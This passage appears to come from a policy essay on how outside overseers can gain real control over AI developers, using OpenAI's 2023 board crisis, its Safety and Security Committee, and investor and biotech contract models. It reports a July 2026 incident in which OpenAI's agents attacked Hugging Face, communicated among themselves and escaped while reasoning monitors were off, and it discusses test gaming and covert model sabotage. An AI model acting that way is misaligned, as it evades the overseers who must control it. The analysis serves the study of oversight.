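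A cap can even turn an investor against safety. Weiss imagines a start-up worth $100 million with two equal shareholders, one of whom has a cap. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, so on average it adds $5 million. The shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million. The result for the other one depends on where the cap is:

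| Cap | Payout if the value falls | Payout if the value rises | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

A very high cap on a shareholder's payout has no effect, and one close to the expected payout makes the shareholder oppose a feature that is good for both the company and the public. A very low cap works best, since even a slight concern for the public would then determine the shareholder's choice, but few investors would fund a company on those terms.

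OpenAI justifies the change partly by its need for money, saying the new structure lets it raise capital and attract talent. All its stockholders now have the same kind of stock, without caps. OpenAI does need the money. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) puts its 2025 loss at $39 billion, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that it will burn another $40 billion in 2027. But Microsoft and SoftBank had both committed billions under the old structure, although SoftBank made part of its money conditional on the change. The caps made capital more expensive and gave investors a reason to demand their removal.

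A company that needs this much money can't be fully independent of the people who supply it. In another of Weiss's examples, a start-up's product would be worth 5 to society as it stands and 15 with an extra safety feature. The start-up is nearly out of cash, and its investor threatens to let it close unless it releases the product now. Even if the person in control cares only about the public, they will give in because 5 is better than nothing, and the public will lose the 10 that the safety feature would have added.

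Altman seems to agree that a developer's ownership matters even when a nonprofit controls it. In September 2026 he postponed OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. According to Mint, he said a listing during a major change in what models can do might pressure the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. If the Foundation's control completely protected safety decisions, a listing wouldn't have this effect. However, OpenAI's private investors also have expectations, and they can refuse to fund the next round.

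### Which terms suit which owner

The table applies these arguments to the main kinds of owner. An overseer will usually want some terms of each kind, so the table shows only where to use leverage first.

| Owner | More weight on | What to ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | Control rights | A veto over releases that survives the next funding round |
| Founders with a voting majority | Specified outcomes | A release test with an outside referee |
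| A listed parent company | Specified outcomes | Tests and reports that the parent itself promises |
| A nonprofit with little or no equity | Specified outcomes | Published tests and a deadline for reporting incidents |
| A nonprofit with a large stake | Control rights | Independent directors and a schedule for selling the stake |
| A government | Specified outcomes | Published results from an evaluator the laboratory doesn't choose |

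Outside investors have the strongest reason to save money on whatever the contract omits, so a longer list of tests may just move the cuts elsewhere. Hart and colleagues expect owners and managers to share the gains from cutting corners, so hiring professional managers doesn't solve the problem. Investor-owned companies are also used to granting vetoes and board seats, and they repeatedly seek more funding.

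The best argument for founder control is that a founder with a voting majority may care about safety more than investors would. But an overseer with one board seat can't do much if the founder changes his mind. A contract helps because a stockholder vote can't cancel it. Anthropic is a mixed case, since its founders share power with a trust. The trust already has a control right, so an overseer would add more by getting a firm release test. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' pledge to charity at $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge is generous, but the founders, like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, can do more good with the money if the share price goes up.

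A nonprofit without a large financial stake already has less reason to cut quality that outsiders can't see, so another board seat would add little. Specified outcomes help the public check that the nonprofit is doing its job. If the nonprofit's stake is as large as the OpenAI Foundation's, the overseer can't rely on the nonprofit having a weaker profit motive and should first try to make the people in control more independent.

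A government is unlikely to give an outsider control over a laboratory it owns. The prison model also predicts that public managers will put too little effort into improving safety, which is a reason to specify the improvements. If the government is in a military race, publishing the results matters even more, because officials may want to keep bad ones secret.

### DeepMind after its sale to Google

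A publicly traded company that wholly owns a laboratory is probably the hardest owner to bargain with, because it appoints the laboratory's managers, pays its bills and usually doesn't need an outside donor's money. The history of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, suggests that even a laboratory's founders can't easily regain control.

DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, but Google never published a list of the board's members. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years after the sale negotiating for an independent legal structure, including one that nonprofits use. They argued that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google ended the talks that spring, and DeepMind's staff learned that an ethics board made up mostly of senior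 Google executives would review their work instead.

Google had little reason to agree, since it already had the right to decide and DeepMind had no money of its own to buy that right back. The researchers could threaten to leave, which is serious in a business that depends on a few hundred people. But they would have lost access to Google's computers, and Google would still have controlled the technology they left behind. The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI were in a stronger position because OpenAI could not safely restructure over their objection.

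Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could have asked for a special share in the laboratory, held by a trust, with a right to approve releases. Google might have paid less or walked away, so a funder who wanted the share to exist might have had to make up the difference. If the right covered only the original company, the trust might have had very little to approve after 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. A seller in the same position should attach the right to the models, the staff and any successor organization as well as to the company.

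## Checking that control works in practice

An overseer can obtain every right on the drafting checklist and still decide very little. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while real authority is effective influence over the decision. An overseer can have the first without the second when she knows less than the people she oversees.

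### Why an uninformed overseer says yes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate are choosing among several projects. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be terrible for both of them, so neither will pick blindly. Each can put effort into studying the projects. If the superior finds out which project suits her best, she orders it. If only the subordinate finds out which suits him best, he proposes it, and she approves because their interests overlap enough that his proposal is better for her than no project. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

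Let E be the chance that the superior is informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. Let α be the share of her possible benefit that she gets, on average, from his favorite project. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect this share of the full benefit:

E + α × (1 − E) × e

The subordinate makes less effort when he expects his superior to overrule him. The table uses a simple formula for this, e = 1 − E, with invented values.

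| Chance that the superior is informed | She decides | He decides | Nothing happens | Her benefit, α = 0.8 | Her benefit, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 16% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

In the first row, the superior has all the formal authority, but the subordinate decides more than three times as often. This doesn't hurt her much if their interests mostly agree. Raising her chance of being informed from 20% to 50% then leaves her slightly worse off, because he stops looking for good projects. If their interests differ more, she gains a lot from being informed more often. A developer that wants light oversight will therefore insist that it and the overseer want the same things.

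A subordinate gains real authority under several conditions, including when the superior is overloaded, when the decision is urgent, and when several superiors share the job. A committee of part-time directors that reviews a model a week before its launch meets all three conditions.

The superior in the model gains nothing from inaction, so she approves proposals she can't judge. An overseer that fears a catastrophe may prefer inaction, which for a new AI model means not releasing it. If the overseer refuses whenever it lacks information, managers who want a release have to supply that information.

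Managers also have a reason to withhold information from a strict board, as Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira showed in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. Suppose the advice is worth 10 to him and he loses 40 whenever he is overruled. With a friendly board that would overrule him a fifth of the time, his average loss is 8, so he shares his plans and the board blocks one in five. With a strict board that would overrule him half the time, his average loss would be 20, so he says nothing and the board blocks none.

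Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board. This remedy works less well for a safety overseer, because an AI developer's managers may not much want the overseer's advice. If the advice were worth only 5, the chief executive would keep quiet even with the friendly board. The overseer therefore needs sources of information that don't depend on what managers choose to share.

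### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the company's chief executive, which is about as strong as a control right gets. When Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, former directors and executives testified about how much the board had known. According to Daily Journal, Helen Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to directors not hearing about things.

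Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, was cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure when she joined, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her testimony that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behavior.

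Senior managers had similar trouble. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If a manager at that level couldn't rely on what she was told about a safety review, a part-time director had little chance of getting reliable information.

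Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, had considered his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he spent months gathering evidence. So at least one member was well informed, but the board depended on his willingness to investigate his own chief executive.

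Musk's lawyers presented this testimony, so it comes from one side of a bitter dispute, and some of the witnesses had lost their board seats in the crisis. When the lawyers asked Altman about the accusations, he mostly said he wasn't aware of them or asked the lawyers to point to specific testimony. Musk lost, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle how well Altman informed the board. Still, several witnesses with different jobs described much the same problem.

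Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that if this was true, a nonprofit's board couldn't accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, but his view seems right, because a board that judges managers only by whether something went wrong learns nothing from their near misses.

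### How staff and Microsoft reversed the dismissal

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. They needed nobody's permission, and no investor had a vote. In a public statement, they said he had not been consistently candid with the board.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that this explanation wasn't enough for a company that had invested in OpenAI and worked closely with it. He was also "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

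Microsoft promised a job to every OpenAI employee and was central to the talks over Altman's return, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave. The offer made their threat credible because they could quit together and continue the same work on the same servers.

Staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to an investment firm, Thrive Capital. The sale closed in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any new shares, a stake worth $1 million at the old price would sell for about $2.8 million at the new one. But during the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of employee share sales and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Employees may also have believed in Altman, and nobody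 can say how many would have signed the threat without a sale pending.

The board could still have refused to take Altman back. But if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled almost none of their work, and Microsoft had no nonprofit above it. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have voted to give in. The Harvard chapter suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the directors misjudged the danger because they were too far from daily operations to sense how staff and Microsoft would react.

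California Insider quotes Altman saying on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work," which he called a governance failure of its own. He also testified that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. Both descriptions are accurate, because the directors had formal authority throughout and used it at the end to approve what others had effectively decided.

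The crisis also changed who held the right. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience.

It's less clear that the dispute was about safety. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors apparently acted partly for safety reasons. Which account is right matters less to an overseer than it might seem, because a board that doubts what its chief executive tells it can't judge his safety decisions either.

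More preparation might have helped. The directors had no detailed public explanation ready and no successor whom the staff would accept. They could have obtained both by consulting Microsoft and senior employees beforehand, but that could also have alerted Altman. An overseer can avoid some of this dilemma by agreeing before any crisis on an interim leader and on continued access to computing power during a change of leadership.

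### Staff with a stake in the company

The Harvard chapter calls employees and suppliers with large profit interests "superstakeholders." OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist ordinary shareholders, who can vote or sue. But a few hundred researchers or a cloud provider can stop the company's work, which a shareholder who disagrees with the board can't do. Start-ups don't have enough cash to pay these employees and suppliers, so they pay them in equity, which gives the people they most need a large interest in the company's profits.

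One remedy is to tie part of employees' pay to safety. A company could promise a set number of shares after three years and deliver fewer if it misses its safety goals. The chapter recommends that an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judge the results, since a board that has drifted from its mission could manipulate them. Some dangers may take longer than three years to appear, but few recruits would wait ten years for their shares. As with any measured target, staff may also neglect whatever the goals leave out.

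The chapter also considers special bonds that a company wouldn't have to repay if it met its social goals. The company could use the proceeds to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But few investors will give up their money for this purpose on the scale that AI requires.

A cheaper option is for an overseer to reduce how much money staff would lose in a dispute. For example, it could ask the buyers in an employee share sale to hold their price for 90 days even if the chief executive changes. Staff who felt strongly about a dismissal could still resign, but fewer would have to choose between accepting the board's decision and protecting their savings.

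Employees don't always side with management. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If an overseer blocks a release for reasons the staff understand and share, the staff's power to leave could help the overseer instead.

### The Safety and Security Committee's record

The SSC can halt a release without dismissing anyone. This power is narrower than the one the board used in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, and probably easier to use, because staff who would resign over such a dismissal are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay.

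Not For Private Gain quotes trial testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays of models twice. Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review also delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that an outside control right has changed what a leading AI developer does. The data requests may be even more encouraging than the formal delays, because they suggest that the committee, unlike the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, doesn't simply approve what it can't judge. If so, managers who want to launch on time have a reason to prepare the data early.

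But Kolter did not give enough detail to measure the committee's influence. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long, or why. Two formal delays would suggest an active committee if it had done ten reviews, but might not if it had done a hundred. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for things they don't mind giving. A dispute that the committee won would be more informative.

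The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents raises harder questions. In May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating with each other but didn't understand what this meant. Monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes.

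If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it made a serious mistake. More likely it didn't know, since even the engineers missed the significance. Kolter's right to see whatever the company's directors see would not have helped if nobody had told the directors. The committee would have needed its own people reading incident logs, or a rule that staff report every escape directly to it, including those they consider minor.

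As of September 2026, there was no public evidence that the committee had any such people. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It still had no chief executive of its own. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The nonprofit has to check the company's safety work, even if it does no safety research itself.

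Cost isn't the obstacle to hiring technical staff. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Twenty technical staff at, say, $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of that.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from before the restructuring and doesn't mention that the committee can require safeguards or stop a deployment. Engineers who follow it during an emergency could easily forget that someone outside the company can intervene.

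### Who sits on the Foundation's board

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. These ties don't directly concern safety, but several of these people could lose money if OpenAI slowed down.

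The Harvard chapter cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. Some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to keep the foundation from adopting the managers' commercial aims. These companies also do better when the foundation's directors think of themselves as the owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards make separation difficult. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but according to the chapter, people with one-year terms are unlikely to feel like owners.

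The Foundation improved its position in September by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to OpenAI Foundation, so two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum under the agreement with California and suggests it may be a public relations move.

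Christiano is an odd choice for a company that only wants reassurance, though the timing does look convenient. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He said the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs and said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

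Christiano's appointment partly answers an objection that Weiss raises about outsiders. A developer can make unsafe decisions because its managers have a conflict of interest or because they fail to recognize a problem. People without a financial stake may be less conflicted, but they usually know less about the technology than the founders do. Christiano knows the technology, but he apparently doesn't serve on the committee full-time, because he also has a government job, in which he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

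Christiano wants the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." By that standard, outsiders need to see what the committee does, since his presence on it is not itself evidence of safety.

### Whether information still reaches the committee

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July incident. The three deny leaking to the press and say they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time.

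OpenAI may have had legitimate grounds for the dismissals, and the letter gives only one side. But even a justified dismissal can keep information from reaching the committee if other employees don't know what they can be fired for. According to the letter, Jasmine Wang reported within minutes that she had accidentally accessed an executive's email, and then lost her job. Even if that account is incomplete, a colleague who hears it may hesitate to report the next mistake. The committee could interview safety staff privately and get written protection for anyone who talks to it.

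Outside evaluators are another source of information. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six from Apollo is to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

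Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access. An overseer could ask that such evaluators report to its committee without redactions, even if the public version has to leave things out.

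OpenAI has recently shown more willingness to stop developing models. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that the company canceled its latest model after testing revealed safety problems and stopped training its most advanced ones. If the SSC ordered this, it would be much stronger evidence of real authority than the two delays. But The News International attributes the decisions to the company and doesn't mention the committee. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before resigning, thinks new rules alone are not enough. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants' use of redundant systems to catch human errors.

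The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year. That report would be the natural place to explain what the committee did. No report had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, about a month before the first anniversary, and OpenAI seems not to have published one by early December.

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to disclose when the committee has used its powers, what part it played before the July incident, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also calls for figures on the committee's funding and staff, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. OpenAI could disclose most of this without revealing trade secrets. For example, it could report how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long.

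### Whether investors should be able to remove guardians

Critics of nonprofit control usually worry that the guardians of a company's mission will do too little, since they have no financial reason to pursue it and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff. Fried and Reiter accept this but also worry that guardians will do too much because nobody holds them accountable. They call it "double trouble" when guardians both hurt investors and set back their own mission.

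Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to end its sales in Israel. The attempt led its owner, Unilever, to make those sales permanent. For about two decades before that, the two sides had settled their disagreements privately. After the directors' announcement, several US states sold their Unilever investments and Unilever's chief executive resigned. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, which ended the problem for Unilever's investors.

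Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did something similar in 2023. They point to the danger to investors, and also note that Murati, Sutskever and other safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies, which may have made OpenAI less safe. They therefore favor a kill switch like the one Anthropic's stockholders had before the public offering.

Investors' power to remove guardians could defeat the purpose of having them. Suppose removing them would cost investors $2 billion in delay and bad publicity. Investors would then lose money by removing guardians over a blocked release that costs $500 million in delay, but they would save money by removing guardians to prevent a cancellation that costs $20 billion. The power therefore limits how much guardians can make investors lose for the sake of safety. This limit matters most for the most capable models, which are worth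 the most to investors and may also be the most dangerous. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such a power may make guardians less effective on safety.

Whether the limit is worth having depends on how bad the guardians' mistakes are compared with the harm they might prevent. In the earlier worked example, an uninformed overseer with a veto was worse than no overseer when a dangerous release did 200 in harm to the public, so a way to remove her would have been useful. When the harm was 2,000, she was much better than no overseer. Someone who expects moderate harms from AI can reasonably agree with Fried and Reiter, while someone who takes Christiano's 15% seriously probably won't.

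The OpenAI case also gives Fried and Reiter less support than they suggest. They describe its guardians as fully insulated from investors. Yet most of the directors who dismissed Altman left soon after he returned, although no investor had a legal right to remove them. Staff and Microsoft effectively had a kill switch already, and it did not deter the directors from acting. Fried and Reiter could answer that a written power is easier to anticipate, so the directors would have been more careful. That is plausible, but even with a written power in place, the directors would have had no better information about Altman and no successor whom the staff would accept.

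Weiss argues that whoever supplies the money, computing power or expertise can influence the guardians informally, whatever the charter says. This problem is harder to fix by changing who can remove whom. He also warns that unusual structures may put off the capital and talent that responsible development needs. An overseer should therefore use some of its leverage to reduce the guardians' dependence on these suppliers, for instance by securing a second source of computing power.

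Guardians can be accountable to someone other than investors. The agreement could let a court or an attorney general remove a guardian for stated reasons, such as neglecting her duties or taking money from a rival. Investors couldn't remove her just because she cost the company money. Someone with no stake in the company would choose her replacement, and any release she had blocked would stay blocked until the replacement had reviewed it.

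### Signs of real and nominal control

An overseer can look for most of these signs before a crisis, when there is still time to bargain for improvements.

| What to check | Control is probably real if | Control is probably nominal if | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of a launch | Managers tell the overseer in time to object | The overseer reads about it online | Toner's testimony about ChatGPT |
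| Missing data | The release waits | The overseer approves it on schedule | Kolter's testimony that data requests delayed models |
| Disagreements | The overseer has won some, and outsiders can learn why | Managers have never objected to anything it asked for | Two formal delays, no pushback and few details |
| Staff | Technical experts work only for the overseer | Part-time directors rely on managers' summaries | No known oversight staff as of September 2026 |
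| Incidents | Reports of minor escapes reach the overseer within days | Engineers decide what is worth passing on | The warning signs that staff missed in May 2026 |
| Private conversations | Employees can talk to the overseer without risking their jobs | Employees don't know what they may say | The letter from the three dismissed researchers |
| Overlapping roles | Most of the people with the power have no job or seat at the company | The same people sit on both sides | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors |
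| The strongest right | A successor, computing power and staff share sales are secure if the overseer uses it | Staff and suppliers can reverse the decision within days | Altman's return in November 2023 |

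## Combining control rights with specified outcomes

A developer can beat a test by training for it, and it can beat an overseer by keeping her uninformed. Doing both at once is harder, so an overseer who can get both kinds of term should usually put them in one agreement. There are four ways to join them:

- A bad result on something measurable can transfer control to the overseer.
- The agreement can set a minimum that every model must meet and still let the overseer stop a model that meets it.
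- A seat on the board or a committee can come with access to records that prove whether the developer kept its other promises.
- The agreement can test how well the overseer does her own job.

### How investors make control depend on results

Venture capitalists have long used contracts that transfer control when specified outcomes occur. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), which Hart cites, studied contracts for 213 investments, obtained from 14 investment firms. Investors could negotiate profits, votes and board seats separately. They typically held about half of the claims on a company's value, but they had a board majority in only 25% of the financings, and founders had one in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, so directors chosen by mutual agreement could decide a dispute.

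Many of these rights depended on later events:

| Term | Share of financings |
|---|---|
| Voting control could change hands with performance | 18% |
| Investors would control the board if the company did badly | 18% |
| Some right depended on financial results | 17% |
| Some right depended on other results, such as approval of a drug | 9% |
| Some right depended on a specified action, such as hiring an executive | 11% |
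| Investors held back part of the money | 15% |
| At least one right depended on a later event, including whether the founder stayed | 73% |

One contract used a non-financial trigger, giving investors a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. A safety overseer could easily set a similar deadline for incident reports, because a late report is as easy to prove as an unfilled post.

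The two kinds of term also tended to appear together. Five of the 14 companies in which investors had the most control had terms that depended on specified actions, compared with none of the 16 in which founders had the most control. Kaplan and Strömberg offer two explanations. Investors may accept a condition that is hard to verify only if they have enough control to decide whether the company met it. Or investors may need control because the contract has many gaps, and some of the conditions then protect the founder from the investors. Both explanations could apply to a safety agreement. A founder would have good reason to want that protection, because an overseer who interprets a vague condition can do so in her own favor.

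In volatile, research-heavy industries, contracts relied less on stated targets and more on shares that founders forfeited if they left or the board dismissed them. This weighs against basing AI oversight mainly on test scores, because safety is at least as hard to measure as a start-up's progress.

The study covered investment firms the researchers already knew, and most of the contracts date from the late 1990s. It also didn't measure whether these terms made companies do better. It shows that experienced investors, bargaining with their clients' money, thought the combination was worth putting in their contracts.

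### Control rights in biotechnology alliances

Large drug companies often pay small biotechnology firms to do research, an arrangement closer to a donor funding an AI laboratory. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, looked for 25 control rights in such contracts and found that the research firm gave up more of them when it was short of money.

ALZA, a drug delivery company, had little more than $1 million in the bank in January 1978 and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on its board, 80% of the votes and a veto over other alliances. ALZA's researchers still worked around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions, and Ciba-Geigy gave up in November 1981. ImmuLogic, an allergy drug developer, avoided ALZA's shortage of cash by selling shares to the public before it looked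 for a partner, and it kept far more control.

In a 1992 alliance, Repligen and Eli Lilly divided control largely by expertise. Repligen had considerable control over developing the main drug, and Lilly ran the marketing. Repligen also controlled manufacturing, but would lose that control if it ran into severe difficulties with regulators. The transfer thus depended on an outside signal that neither company could easily fake. An AI overseer has few such signals until governments start inspecting models.

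Control that an overseer gets from a desperate developer may not last. Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, examined 200 biotechnology agreements. Agreements that companies signed when outside money was scarce and that gave the large partner most of the control were significantly less successful than the rest. The parties were also more likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market recovered.

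Drug companies worry that researchers will spend their money on other projects, much as a donor might worry that a laboratory will relabel ordinary work as safety research. Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied 580 agreements, some of which address this worry by letting the funder end the project for almost any reason and take broad rights to the results. This right appeared in 15% of agreements that named no specific product and 9% of those that did, as their theory predicts, since research without a named product is harder to specify in a contract. In the theory, the funder must also pay when it ends a project, so that it doesn't end good projects just to take the results. A safety overseer should be wary of copying that payment, because an overseer who has to pay for every halt will order too few.

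### When the losses fall on outsiders

An investor who takes control of a healthy company and ruins it loses money. Someone who oversees AI on the public's behalf may lose nothing by blocking a safe model or approving a dangerous one, so she needs some other reason to be careful.

Investors also give up control after a success, which is when a safety overseer may need it most. In 95% of the financings that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the investors' special shares were set to convert to ordinary shares if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid.

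Another difficulty is that the parties can change the terms later. Investors and companies did so in about 30% of later financing rounds, sometimes waiving a milestone the company had to reach before it got more money. If the company then failed, those who had agreed to the waiver bore most of the loss. But when a donor and a laboratory waive a safety test, most of the people at risk have no say. The idea of making control depend on a provable event therefore carries over to AI fairly well, but the investors' choice of events and their freedom to waive terms do not.

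In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether an online platform, such as a shop, may refuse an AI agent that acts for a customer. Their model includes harm to third parties. Under their preferred rule, an agent that meets a verifiable safety standard gets protected access, and the platform may refuse any agent that fails. In simulations with assumed values, this rule does better than giving either side full control. But the platform can't refuse an agent that passes, which is a serious drawback if developers learn to game the standard.

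### Two ways to stop a release

In the earlier numerical example, the gamed test catches 30% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones, while the informed overseer catches 80% and wrongly stops 20%.

Suppose that either of them can stop a release and that their mistakes are independent. A dangerous model gets out only if both miss it, so the share of dangerous models they stop is

d = 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86.

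A safe model gets out only if neither objects, so the share of safe models they stop is

f = 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24.

If a dangerous release does 200 in harm, the total value is 60 − 48f + 28d, which is 72.6 with both the overseer and the test and 72.8 with the overseer alone. Adding the test is therefore very slightly worse. If the harm is 1,000, the formula becomes −100 − 48f + 188d, which is 50.2 with both and 40.8 with the overseer alone.

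| Arrangement | d | f | Value, harm of 200 | Value, harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed test alone | 0.3 | 0.05 | 66 | −46 |
| Informed overseer alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Either can stop a release | 0.86 | 0.24 | 72.6 | 50.2 |
| Overseer can act only if the test fails | 0.24 | 0.01 | 66.2 | −55.4 |
| Ban on release | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Adding the test raises f by 0.04, which loses 48 × 0.04 = 1.92. It also raises d by 0.06, which gains 0.06 × 0.2 × (H − 60), where H is the harm. The gain exceeds the loss when H is above 220, so even a poor test is worth adding to a good overseer unless the possible harm is fairly mild. With a harm of 2,000, two stops are worth 22.2, which is still less than a complete ban is worth.

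In the fourth row, the overseer gets a veto only after the model fails the test. She is as well informed as before, but she cannot act on the 70% of dangerous models that pass. With a harm of 1,000, this is worse than letting the gamed test block releases automatically. A failed test should therefore give an overseer additional powers, but her basic right to halt a model should not depend on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the better arrangement in this respect because it can stop a release that the company's own thresholds allow.

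The result depends heavily on the assumption that the overseer and the test make independent mistakes. An overseer who relies on the developer's test report will tend to miss the same models as the test. If the test catches only dangerous models that she would have caught anyway, d stays at 0.8 while f still rises to 0.24, so adding the test only makes the result worse. She may also check less carefully if she knows there is a test. If her own catch rate drops from 80% to 70%, the two stops together are worth 37 at a harm of 1,000, less than her check alone was worth at 80%. She needs her own evidence, and she should probably write down her opinion before she sees the score.

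### Turning information into proof

A committee member who knows the developer cut its testing short can prove it only if she can get the original logs and show them to a referee, so her seat should give her the right to do both.

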